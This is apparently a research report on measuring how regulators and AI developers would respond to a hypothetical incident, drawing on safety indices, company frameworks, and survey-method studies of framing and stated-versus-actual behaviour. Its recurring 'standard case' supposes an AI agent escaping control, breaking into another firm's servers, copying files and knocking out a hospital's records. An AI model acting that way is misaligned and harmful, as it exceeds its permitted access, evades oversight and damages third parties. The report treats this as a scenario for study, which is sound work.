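One question asks whether the company has a written policy that requires it to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if it will never release the model. OpenAI answered that it has no such requirement. Google DeepMind chose "Other" and quoted the passage in its framework about aiming to share information. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, appears to be the company that answered that its policy requires prompt disclosure to a regulator. Anthropic and Meta seem to have skipped the question, as the instructions allow. Like the frameworks, the question concerns a test result, so a company could answer "yes" and still have no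 rule about telling anyone that its agent had broken into another firm.

The other question lists five parts of an emergency response and asks which of them the company has:

- a tested ability to return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular functions worldwide
- at least one full live drill in the past year
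- a written plan with a threshold for starting the response, a named commander and a duty roster that covers every hour
- a 24-hour channel to the relevant government agencies

These would matter in different variants of the standard case. Returning to an earlier version of the model would help while the company still controls every copy, but would do very little in the open-weights variant. The duty roster would matter most in the hospital variant.

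OpenAI ticked none of the five options and described its arrangements in its own words. It can roll back models worldwide, and did so in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, too flattering. It has formal plans, escalation thresholds and staff on call. The reply doesn't mention a live drill or a 24-hour channel to government, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI lacks these or left them out. This problem is common when respondents can write a paragraph instead of choosing from fixed options. In the 2025 edition, Z.ai claimed all five.

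Five of the nine companies replied to the 2026 survey:

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Replied to survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | No |
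| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The five companies that replied also have the five highest scores, but replying can't explain much of the difference. It is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, and reviewers could give each indicator any weight. If they had weighted all ten equally, replying would account for 1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60 of the overall score. Going from 0 (an F) to 4.0 (an A) on that indicator would then add about 0.07 points. That is enough to reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, but much less than the 0.45 gap between Meta and Alibaba.

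Not answering can also hurt a company's rating indirectly, because reviewers then have less evidence for the survey's other indicators. The Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Researchers comparing stated responses should record a missing answer as missing. Scoring it as "would not report" would make Mistral appear to have refused something it may never have considered.

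The grades also measure more than readiness for an incident. Z.ai claimed the most complete emergency arrangements of any company in the 2025 edition but got a D- overall in 2026, partly because it has published no safety framework. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company that disagrees with the ban can lose marks on that indicator even if it would handle a break-in well.

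The Institute can't check the companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. The published replies also seem to contain at least one mistake. The survey asked each company whether it had released the same version of its latest model that it had tested. The reply under OpenAI's name discusses "3.1 Pro", a Google model, in the same words as Google DeepMind's reply. Sending each company its answers to check before publication would catch such errors.

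With one extra survey question, the index could describe the standard case and ask companies whom they would tell within 72 hours: the victim, their own government, the victim's government, other developers, or nobody yet. All nine companies would then answer about the same event, which neither their frameworks nor the current survey requires.

### Exercises with the government

CISA held two exercises in 2024. More than fifty experts attended the first, a four-hour exercise in June at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The second took place in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, and its scenario was an incident in the financial sector. CISA used both to prepare the playbook it published in January 2025.

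Like the exercises, the playbook gives one joint answer, so it doesn't record what Microsoft or any other company would have done alone. It also fits the standard case poorly. It defines an incident as a threat to an AI system, to systems that the AI system enables or creates, or to information stored on any of these. That definition works when criminals attack a chatbot, but in the standard case the AI system is the intruder and the damage is on another firm's ordinary servers, so a company's lawyer could doubt whether the playbook applies.

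### Rehearsals inside the companies

Companies also rehearse by themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe involving AI. The executives expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they thought a major event would come within six to twelve months.

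As Curi describes it, the planning is mostly about politics. The companies expect a public revolt and a rush to legislate, and they are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress beforehand. Executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move fast to shut down AI. They also expected obstacles, such as an economy that depends on building data centres and the many open-weight models that anyone can already download.

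An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of possible scenarios, and said the company does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The statement doesn't mention a revolt or Congress, and Anthropic declined to comment, so the account of the political planning rests on Axios's reporting.

The companies have not published the scenarios, the names or posts of the participants, or the decisions they reached. Outsiders can't tell whether two companies rehearsed similar events, whether anyone practised warning a victim, or whether an exercise changed any plan. The report is good evidence that companies expect an AI incident to become a political crisis, but it can't support a comparison between them.

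The list of six responses, which runs from reporting an incident to cooperating abroad, leaves out lobbying, although lobbying seems to be the response that these companies have prepared most. A questionnaire that offered only those six would miss it.

### Revisions, discretion and publicity

A company's answer may be out of date by the time anyone compares it with a rival's. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its ninth version since September 2023 and its fifth since February 2026. Two revisions took effect between 20 April, when the Future of Life Institute sent out its survey, and 3 June, when it stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's framework stayed the same for longer, but in August *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it.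 Each stated response therefore needs the date and version of the text it came from.

Revisions sometimes follow a missed commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that in its first year under the policy it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The new version extended the limit to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that the longer interval would prevent rushed and poorer tests. But a researcher who read only the new version would not learn that the company had missed the old deadline.

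The wording also leaves a lot to the company's judgment. Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is "material", which authorities are "appropriate", and whether telling them would help the safety of AI. Even a threshold that seems precise can have two meanings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. This could mean that AI capabilities would advance twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive, so version 3.1 specified the first meaning. If two companies used the same sentence but interpreted it differently, readers of their frameworks would not see the difference until an incident occurred.

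Finally, companies' answers serve as public relations as well as information. The Institute told companies that it would publish their survey replies in full and asked them not to include anything confidential. It hopes its grades will create reputational pressure, which gives companies good reason to describe their strengths and leave out the rest. The Institute concludes that the commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to their practice, because their leaders' reassuring public messages differ from how the companies do business and lobby. Anonymous replies from staff, like those that the whistleblower support group AIWI collects, could reveal some of what an official reply omits.

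### Promises as a record and a duty

The published commitments still have some value. Because Anthropic logs its changes and publishes old versions, anyone can see which promise it dropped and when. Critics could accuse the four companies of weakening their pause pledges only because those pledges were in writing.

A promise can also be too ambitious to keep. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 rewrite, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. That must be right for someone using the policy as a forecast, since a promise the company keeps predicts its conduct better than one it abandons. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and points out that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

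In California, some of these promises now have legal force. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If they break it, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. New York and Illinois will also require published frameworks from January 2027.

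The law may affect what companies are willing to promise. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the European code. The Preparedness Framework still contains internal practices that go beyond the law. The legal duty probably applies only to the document a company publishes to satisfy the statute, so the company can keep more ambitious promises in a separate document, where breaking them would damage only its reputation. Lawyers also have a reason to prefer phrases like "aim to", because vague promises are harder to break.

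SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that they evade oversight, and how it responds to critical safety incidents. A Californian company's framework should therefore explain how it tries to stop an agent from escaping during an internal test. But the standard case is not a critical safety incident, so the framework need not explain what the company would do after the agent escaped.

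## How wording and setting change the answers

The standard case given to regulators and companies can be worded in many ways without changing the facts, and the wording can affect the answers. In a classic psychology study, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the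 certain option.

Saving 200 people out of 600 means letting 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. A change in answers caused by how the same facts are presented is called a *framing effect*. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to people's tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to take risks to avoid losses.

AI incidents can also be worded in both ways. A researcher could write that the agent in the standard case copied 2,000 of the firm's 10,000 files, or that it left 8,000 of them untouched. This choice doesn't involve a gamble, but wording can also affect judgements of how bad something is. Lerman, a political scientist at Berkeley, and her co-authors described real social problems to the public in logically equivalent positive and negative terms, and found that the wording consistently affected how people evaluated the problems.

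### Options, order, translation and audience

The list of options can also steer respondents. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians favoured whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo more than ordinary citizens did. In the standard case, "wait for the company's own investigation" would probably gain support if the researcher described it as current practice.

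Earlier questions may influence later answers. An official who has just said that the law requires no report may feel obliged to call the incident minor when next asked how serious it is. Researchers can randomise the order of questions, which stops any such effect from favouring one version of the case and lets them measure it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, did this in a survey about a country building nuclear weapons and detected no order effect that mattered.

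Comparisons between countries usually need translations. To study politicians in three countries, Sheffer and Loewen (2019) wrote a version of the disease problem in Canadian English and used French, Dutch and Hebrew translations. To translate "report" in the standard case, a German translator would have to choose between *melden*, which suggests notifying an authority, and *berichten*, which can mean simply telling someone. That choice might make German officials seem more or less willing to report than British ones. A researcher could test for this in a country with two official languages by asking bilingual officials to answer in a language chosen at random.

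Answers also depend on who will hear them. *Social desirability bias* is systematic misreporting on sensitive topics, usually in a way that makes the respondent look good. An official who would probably do nothing may say they would warn the victim, especially if a superior will read the reply. The best tests for this bias compare people's answers with what they actually do, as researchers have done with employers.

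Reminding politicians that the public is watching has had mixed effects on their answers. *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*, the supplement to the study of Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians, describes a vote on whether to put another $100 million into a failing loan programme for small businesses. Some of the 382 politicians were given only the basic scenario, while others also read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking for their position. Support was 86% in the first group and 81% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But in Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, reminders of accountability changed the risks that 440 American local politicians said they would take.

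Anonymity is the simplest remedy for social desirability bias, but it is hard to promise in a small office. Researchers can also vary many details at once, so that no single answer reveals what the respondent cared about. In *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?*, Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto (2021) tested this in two studies, one on environmental conservation and one on candidates for Congress, by comparing a design that varied every feature with one that varied only the sensitive feature. Varying every feature appeared to reduce the bias by about two-thirds of the sensitive feature's estimated effect. They call the results exploratory because some of them changed with the statistical model.

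### What respondents read into a detail

Suppose a researcher tells half the officials that the developer in the standard case is American and the other half that it is Chinese, and the second group rates the incident as more urgent. That group may have been responding to the developer's nationality itself, or they may have assumed that the Chinese state was behind the intrusion or that the company would refuse to cooperate. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise recommended very different responses depending on whom they blamed, so an unstated assumption about state involvement could easily account for the whole difference.

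The missing condition is information equivalence, which every factorial survey needs. Dafoe and colleagues state it formally. For every respondent,

> background beliefs after reading version 1 = background beliefs after reading version 0

Background beliefs are what the respondent assumes about everything except the detail under study. Random assignment makes the two groups alike before they read the text, but it doesn't guarantee that their background beliefs will match afterwards, because they can still imagine different incidents. The problem is common, yet Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of it in only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed.

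To measure it, they surveyed 3,080 Americans in July 2015. Respondents read that a country would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and that it was, or was not, a democracy. They then said whether they would support using force against the country. The researchers also asked them about ten background facts, such as the country's region, wealth, main religion and trade with the United States. Most of these questions were *placebo tests*, which look for an effect that should not exist. They covered conditions ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to see those conditions as results of democracy.

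In the basic version, the two groups differed on all ten facts. People who had read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States. Dafoe and colleagues explain this by modeling respondents as realistic reasoners, who know which features go together in the world and update their beliefs accordingly. A researcher can use this model to predict respondents' hidden assumptions. For example, if a scenario involves a Chinese AI company, respondents will probably assume it has the features that usually appear in news about such companies.

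### Remedies and their limits

Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. They first told respondents that the situation was general and did not concern any particular country, but this made almost no difference.

The second was to state more of the background. One version of the survey specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength. The two groups' beliefs about the country then differed less on those facts and closely related ones, but still differed greatly on its region, wealth, religion, race and oil. Adding details eventually makes a case hard to believe. A Californian official might doubt a text in which a Chinese developer has no contact with its government and answers every question within a day. An added detail can also widen the difference between the groups. If the survey had placed the country in the Middle East, "not a democracy" would have been an even stronger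 hint about its religion.

Naming a real country supplies a lot of background in one word. In a related experiment, naming Iran reduced the hidden differences but did not remove them, and it also limited the conclusions to Iran.

The third remedy, the *embedded natural experiment*, was the most effective. Respondents read that chance determined the detail under study. In one version of the survey, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives. Respondents have little reason to infer anything about the country's religion or trade from where a bullet landed. The two groups' assumptions became much more alike, even on facts that the second remedy had stated outright.

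But a scenario about a coup describes only the kind of country where coups happen, and respondents thought it much more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe. The chance event can also have its own effects, such as sympathy for a wounded president. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a reversed version, in which the assassination of a dictator led to democracy, and got a similar result. Another experiment used a lottery for childcare places at work, and some hidden differences remained, possibly because the text didn't give the odds. Winners may have assumed that the firm offered more places than losers thought it did.

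In every version of the nuclear survey, Americans were less willing to attack a democracy, and the effect was slightly larger in the version with the assassination attempt. So a failure of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a finding, but a researcher can't know whether it has without checking.

An embedded natural experiment would work well for the hospital outage in the standard case. Officials who read about an outage may assume that the agent was unusually capable or the company unusually careless. To avoid this, both versions of the text could say that the agent shut down one of two identical servers. In one version that server held a hospital's live records, and in the other it held an old backup, so the agent and the company are the same in both.

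Nationality is harder, because chance rarely decides it. The text could describe a Singaporean developer whose owner received equal bids from an American and a Chinese firm and drew lots between them. Officials would then have no reason to think that the developer had been less careful before the sale if the Chinese firm won. They might still expect the Chinese state to influence it afterwards, but that influence would result from Chinese ownership and so is part of the effect being measured. The result would apply to a developer that had recently been sold, and few real cases are like that.

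Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose measuring the assumption instead of preventing it, by giving only some respondents the missing information. For example, half of the officials in each nationality group could read that investigators had ruled out any government role. If "Chinese" raised the urgency rating by 0.8 points when the text didn't mention a government role and by 0.3 when it ruled one out, the other 0.5 points would come from the assumption of state involvement. This works only if the added sentence changes that one belief, and an official might find such a firm denial suspicious.

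A researcher who wants to know whether officials treat equal cases equally has to remove these assumptions. But officials will make the same assumptions when a real Chinese company loses control of an agent, so a researcher who wants to forecast their response to that event should leave the assumptions in place and ask officials what they assumed.

### Abstract and detailed scenarios

Some researchers prefer a bare scenario with unnamed actors, and others prefer one that reads like a news report. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of this choice in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* by repeating three well-known experiments with members of online survey panels, varying how abstract each one was.

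Calling a scenario hypothetical made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments. In one, some respondents read that a politician's endorsement was real and others read that it was hypothetical. Researchers who use fixed scenarios can therefore tell respondents that the incident is invented.

In two experiments, names mattered only when they belonged to well-known politicians. The first tested 4,462 people's support for using nuclear weapons against an unnamed country, Syria, Bolivia or the fictional Malaguay. Whichever target was used, people supported a nuclear strike more when it had a clear military advantage over conventional weapons. The second tested 4,039 people's views on immigration policy. An endorsement from the opposing party had a larger effect if it came from Donald Trump or Joe Biden than if it came from an invented politician, but endorsements from little-known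 senators did not. A scenario that names OpenAI or DeepSeek is probably closer to the Trump and Biden case, since officials who work on AI already have opinions about both companies.

These tests mainly measured whether a name changed the effect of another detail. Comparisons of institutions also depend on average answers, which a name could raise or lower without changing the effect of any other detail.

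Extra detail weakened the effects but never changed their direction. In the nuclear experiment, the long original text produced a smaller effect than a shortened one. In a 4,491-person experiment on trade deals, background relevant to the decision reduced the effect, while filler did not reduce it significantly. Respondents who read longer texts were also worse at remembering the detail that the researchers had varied.

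A short version of the standard case would therefore be better for finding out whether an outage matters to officials at all, and a long one for estimating how much it matters relative to the other matters they handle. Since length changes the size of effects, a researcher should not compare one regulator's sensitivity, measured with a paragraph, to another's, measured with a four-page briefing.

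### Officials compared with the public

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary citizens, but the politicians in the study by Sheffer and colleagues, who make decisions for a living, were no harder to sway. The table shows the share of 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens who chose the gamble in the disease problem.

| | Politicians, lives saved | Politicians, deaths | Citizens, lives saved | Citizens, deaths |
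|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 41% | 83% | 32% | 74% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% | 37% | 72% |
| Israel | 53% | 69% | 39% | 66% |
| All three | 41% | 80% | 36% | 71% |

Describing the outcomes as deaths raised the share who gambled by 39 points among politicians and 35 among citizens. Politicians were also more willing to extend the failing loan programme (84%, compared with 71% of citizens). Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency to keep funding something because of past losses. However, support was no higher when the programme had lost $200 million than when it had lost $50 million, so politicians may just like such programmes more.

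The broadest evidence is a 2022 meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard. It covers experiments on both the public and political elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups reacted differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%).

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed that Kertzer's result survives many checks, but they doubt how much it shows. When they dropped 23 comparisons that were not real political treatments and pooled similar ones, the share with a significant difference between the groups rose to 23%. Only 28 of the treatments had clearly affected the public, and only 30 the elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike however much they differ.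 The groups differed in 43% of the 28 cases where the treatment affected the public, and in 63% of the 30 where it affected the elites. The 43% and 63% figures are probably too high, because selecting treatments with a significant effect in one group favours those whose effect in that group was exaggerated by chance.

Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of people who had received no treatment. The averages for elites and citizens were strongly correlated, at 0.87 where 1 is perfect. This supports using citizen surveys to learn about elites more than the war crimes experiment does, since different things swayed law students and federal judges there. Legal training may matter more in an appeal than political experience does in a policy choice. For AI incidents, a survey of citizens could help researchers choose which details to test on officials. There is no reason to assume that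 officials would resist a slanted text.

### Why identical wording is not enough

Giving every institution the same text keeps slanted wording from distorting the comparison only if the slant affects them all equally. The following invented numbers show the share of officials at six institutions who would order the company to suspend the agent under two wordings of the same facts. In the loss wording, the agent copied 2,000 of the firm's 10,000 files, and in the gain wording, it left 8,000 untouched.

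| Institution | Loss wording | Gain wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Q | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| R | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| S | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| T | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| U | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Changing the wording shifts P and Q by the same 20 points. P is 10 points stricter than Q with either wording, so a researcher could use either one and rank them correctly. R and S have the same average, but the wording affects R more. R seems 10 points stricter than S with the loss wording and 10 points more lenient with the gain wording, so a researcher who used only one wording would find a difference that doesn't appear in the averages. T and U look identical with the loss wording but differ by 20 points with the gain wording, so a researcher who used only the loss wording would miss that difference.

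The general rule follows from writing each institution's average as *m* and its framing effect as *s*. Its answer is *m* + *s*/2 with the loss wording and *m* − *s*/2 with the gain wording. For two institutions, the gap is therefore

> with the loss wording: (m₁ − m₂) + (s₁ − s₂)/2
>
> with the gain wording: (m₁ − m₂) − (s₁ − s₂)/2

If a change in wording shifts two institutions' answers equally, the gap between them is the same under both wordings. Otherwise, a single wording can't separate the difference in their average answers (m₁ − m₂) from the difference in their framing effects (s₁ − s₂). With two wordings, the average of the two gaps gives m₁ − m₂, and the difference between the gaps gives s₁ − s₂. Every institution should therefore receive both wordings, with each of its officials randomly assigned to one. Showing each official both would work less well, because many would notice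 that the facts were the same and repeat their first answer.

Framing effects seem to differ between countries. In the disease problem, Israeli citizens were more willing to gamble than Belgians when the text described lives saved (39% to 32%) and less willing when it described deaths (66% to 74%). A researcher who had used only one of the texts would have ranked the two countries wrongly for the other. The framing effect was 42 points in Belgium and 27 in Israel. If the two publics reacted alike, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred studies. This is the widest gap among three possible comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The politicians' answers showed the same reversal, although only 29 of the politicians were Israeli. The translation could be the cause, since the Belgian sample came from Dutch-speaking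 Flanders and the Israelis presumably read Hebrew, but someone ranking the countries from one text would still make the same error.

In a real incident, an institution will first hear from a journalist, a victim or the company, and each will describe it differently. Averaging an institution's answers over two wordings therefore doesn't give its true position either. The useful finding about R and S is that R's decision depends more than S's on who reports the incident first.

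The remedy requires a large sample. With 80 officials at each of two institutions, half of them given each wording, the gap between the institutions' averages has a margin of error of about 16 points. The margin for the difference between their framing effects is twice that, about 31 points, so even the 20-point difference between the framing effects of R and S would be too small to detect.

Where only one person answers for each country, as in a legal questionnaire, the researcher can't assign wordings at random. The scenario should then state both that the agent copied 2,000 of the 10,000 files and that it left 8,000. Identical wording can also describe different situations in different countries. "The developer is Chinese" means a foreign company to an official in Sacramento and a domestic one to an official in Beijing. To compare their answers, a researcher would have to ask each official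 about both a domestic developer and a foreign one.

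## Survey answers compared with later behaviour

Good wording makes institutions' answers comparable, but it doesn't show that they would act as they say. Testing that requires comparing their stated responses with their observed behaviour, which nobody seems to have done for AI incidents. Studies that made this comparison for hotel owners, employers, voters and doctors disagree about how closely hypothetical answers match behaviour.

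### Hotel owners and employers

In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere, a Stanford professor, drove across the United States with a young Chinese student and his wife, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the owners to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who answered, 118 said no.

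Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that later writers misread LaPiere's result as a mismatch between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere used "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, so the owners' conduct was better evidence of their attitudes than the questionnaire, which had failed to measure them. The questionnaire also asked about a category of people, whereas the staff had dealt with a particular couple who had money to spend and were accompanied by an American professor. And the person who answered the questionnaire may not have been the one who let the couple in.

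Some seventy years later the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian found an error in the other direction. Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* (2005) describes their experiment. Male students with invented CVs, some reporting a drug conviction, applied for 350 entry-level jobs in Milwaukee. The employers called back 17% of the white applicants with a conviction and 5% of the black ones. Several months later, interviewers telephoned the employers and described a similar applicant. More than 60% of those who answered said they were somewhat or very likely to hire him, whether the interviewer had described him as white or black.

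That gap partly overstates how far the employers departed from their answers, because a real applicant competes with other people. Only 34% of employers called back white applicants who had the same qualifications and no conviction. A conviction halved a white man's chance of a callback, which is only somewhat worse than the employers' answers implied. But a black man with a conviction was only about 15% as likely to be called back as a white man without one. The employers' answers were roughly right about how they treat a conviction but badly wrong about how they treat race.

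The employers' answers didn't identify the more willing ones either. Pager had both an answer and a real decision for about 150 employers. Roughly 7% of those who said they would probably hire the man had called him back, as had roughly 7% of those who said they probably wouldn't. Only 11 employers in this group had called him, so a weak link between answers and callbacks could have gone unnoticed. Still, ranking these employers by their answers would have given almost no information about which were more likely to call, and most comparisons of institutions aim to produce a ranking.

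### Citizenship votes in Switzerland

The best result for hypothetical cases comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on whether to give citizenship to individual immigrants. Residents received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant and voted by secret ballot. Because the leaflets contain what the voters knew, researchers can estimate from the real results how much each characteristic affected the vote.

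*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared those estimates with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities. The survey described invented applicants by the seven attributes on the leaflets: sex, age, country of origin, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. Each respondent completed ten screens in one of five designs. The errors in this table are the differences, in percentage points, between the survey and the real votes across 21 effects.

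| Design | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants side by side in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| Two applicants described in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant described in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |

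In the real referendums, voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other applicant characteristic had nearly as large an effect. The best survey design reproduced this gap almost exactly, even though the survey took place more than ten years later and respondents had a reason to hide their bias, because the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin.

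The single-paragraph design looks most like the leaflets, yet it detected no penalty by origin. Hainmueller and colleagues think that respondents paid less attention when they had nothing to compare. Those who saw two applicants at once spent about 60% more time on the task, and fewer of them accepted everybody. People who accept everybody shrink every estimated effect, because they react to no detail. But this alone would have reduced the penalty from 17 points in the best design to about 11 in the worst (17 × 28 ÷ 44), and the actual drop was larger. Seeing two applicants together may also make people notice a difference they would otherwise ignore. For the standard case, this is a reason to show officials two versions at a time, as long as the order of the pairs is random.

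The choice of respondents mattered even more. When students and staff at a university in Zurich took the version that makes people choose one of two applicants, the largest error rose to 28 points. They did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, but they penalised Germans and Austrians sizeably. Law students were also poor substitutes for federal judges in the war crimes case, though they were compared with the judges' answers to the same hypothetical, whereas the Zurich respondents were compared with real decisions.

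Even the best design underestimated the overall rejection rate, with results implying that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants when they had rejected 37%.

### Apprenticeships in Germany

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, aimed to test surveys more fairly than the Milwaukee study had. In 2022 they sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships, one to each. Each applicant had a German or Turkish name and had either finished upper secondary school or then started and dropped out of a university course. Eight weeks later, they invited the same employers to an online survey without mentioning the earlier application. The 480 who completed it each rated eight applicants from a cover letter, CV and school certificate much like the originals, then decided whom to invite.

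| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a Turkish name on the chance of an invitation | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of an abandoned university course | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Share of applicants invited | 54% | 59% |

The +2.8 could be due to chance, but the gap between it and −5.0 is too large for that. The survey's estimate for ethnicity has a margin of error of about two points, so the survey had enough respondents to detect a penalty of seven.

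Forster and Neugebauer had expected employers to conceal ethnic discrimination, which is illegal, and to be frank about education. But the employers' answers about education matched the real results no better than their answers about ethnicity. Forster and Neugebauer then looked at respondents whose answers might be more reliable, such as people who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering, people who took longer over each applicant, and people who chose the apprentices alone. None of these groups' answers came closer to the real results.

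Only 16% of the employers completed the survey, so one check was to repeat the analysis of the real applications using only the 480 sent to those employers. The survey estimates still did not match the estimates from the applications. But this check is weak, because with 480 applications the margin of error on the effect of a name is about nine points, which is larger than the seven-point effect it was meant to detect.

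Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, objects that the two experiments differed too much to compare. The survey added applicants with lower qualifications and with better and worse grades, and a wider range in one detail can change how much weight people give to the others. The names and photographs also differed, and the employers knew the researchers could identify them. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 ratings were of applicants who matched those in the other experiment in education, grades and social background.

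In *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply that some of these differences are unavoidable. An employer who saw the same applicant twice would have recognised the experiment, and in real life every applicant competes with people the researcher can't see. When they adjusted for the names and photographs in the survey, the survey's estimates hardly changed. In *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth have since reanalysed the data and report that the original results do not hold up in every check. They think differences between occupational fields explain those results better, and they defend the method for studying hiring.

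The dispute is bad news for forecasting whichever side is right. If Pickett is right, new photographs and a wider range of grades were enough to make people who hire apprentices for a living miss a seven-point effect. A scenario written before an AI incident will differ from the actual incident by much more than those two changes.

### Levels and drivers

Survey answers can be used to predict both the *level* of a response and its *drivers*. The level is how often the response happens, such as the share of employers who call an applicant back. The drivers are the details that make it more or less likely, such as the applicant's name. In the model of two regulators' ratings, the level is the average answer and the drivers are the b's. *Hypothetical bias*, the error that arises because a hypothetical choice has no consequences for the respondent, can affect predictions of both.

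| Study | Stated level | Observed level | Did the survey find the drivers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, United States | 92% would refuse Chinese guests | 1 refusal in 251 visits | Not tested |
| Employers, Milwaukee | Over 60% likely to hire a man with a drug conviction | 17% called back if white, 5% if black | Missed race |
| Voters, Switzerland | 21% rejections | 37% rejections | Yes, in the best design |
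| Employers, Germany | 59% invited | 54% invited | Missed ethnicity and education |

Answers to the Swiss survey correctly predicted what influenced voters, but not how often they voted no. In the German survey, the overall rate was within five points of the real one, but the answers were wrong about both drivers of the decisions. The close match in the German rates was probably partly luck, because the survey included weaker applicants who had no counterpart in the real applications. Without them, the survey rate would have been about 61%.

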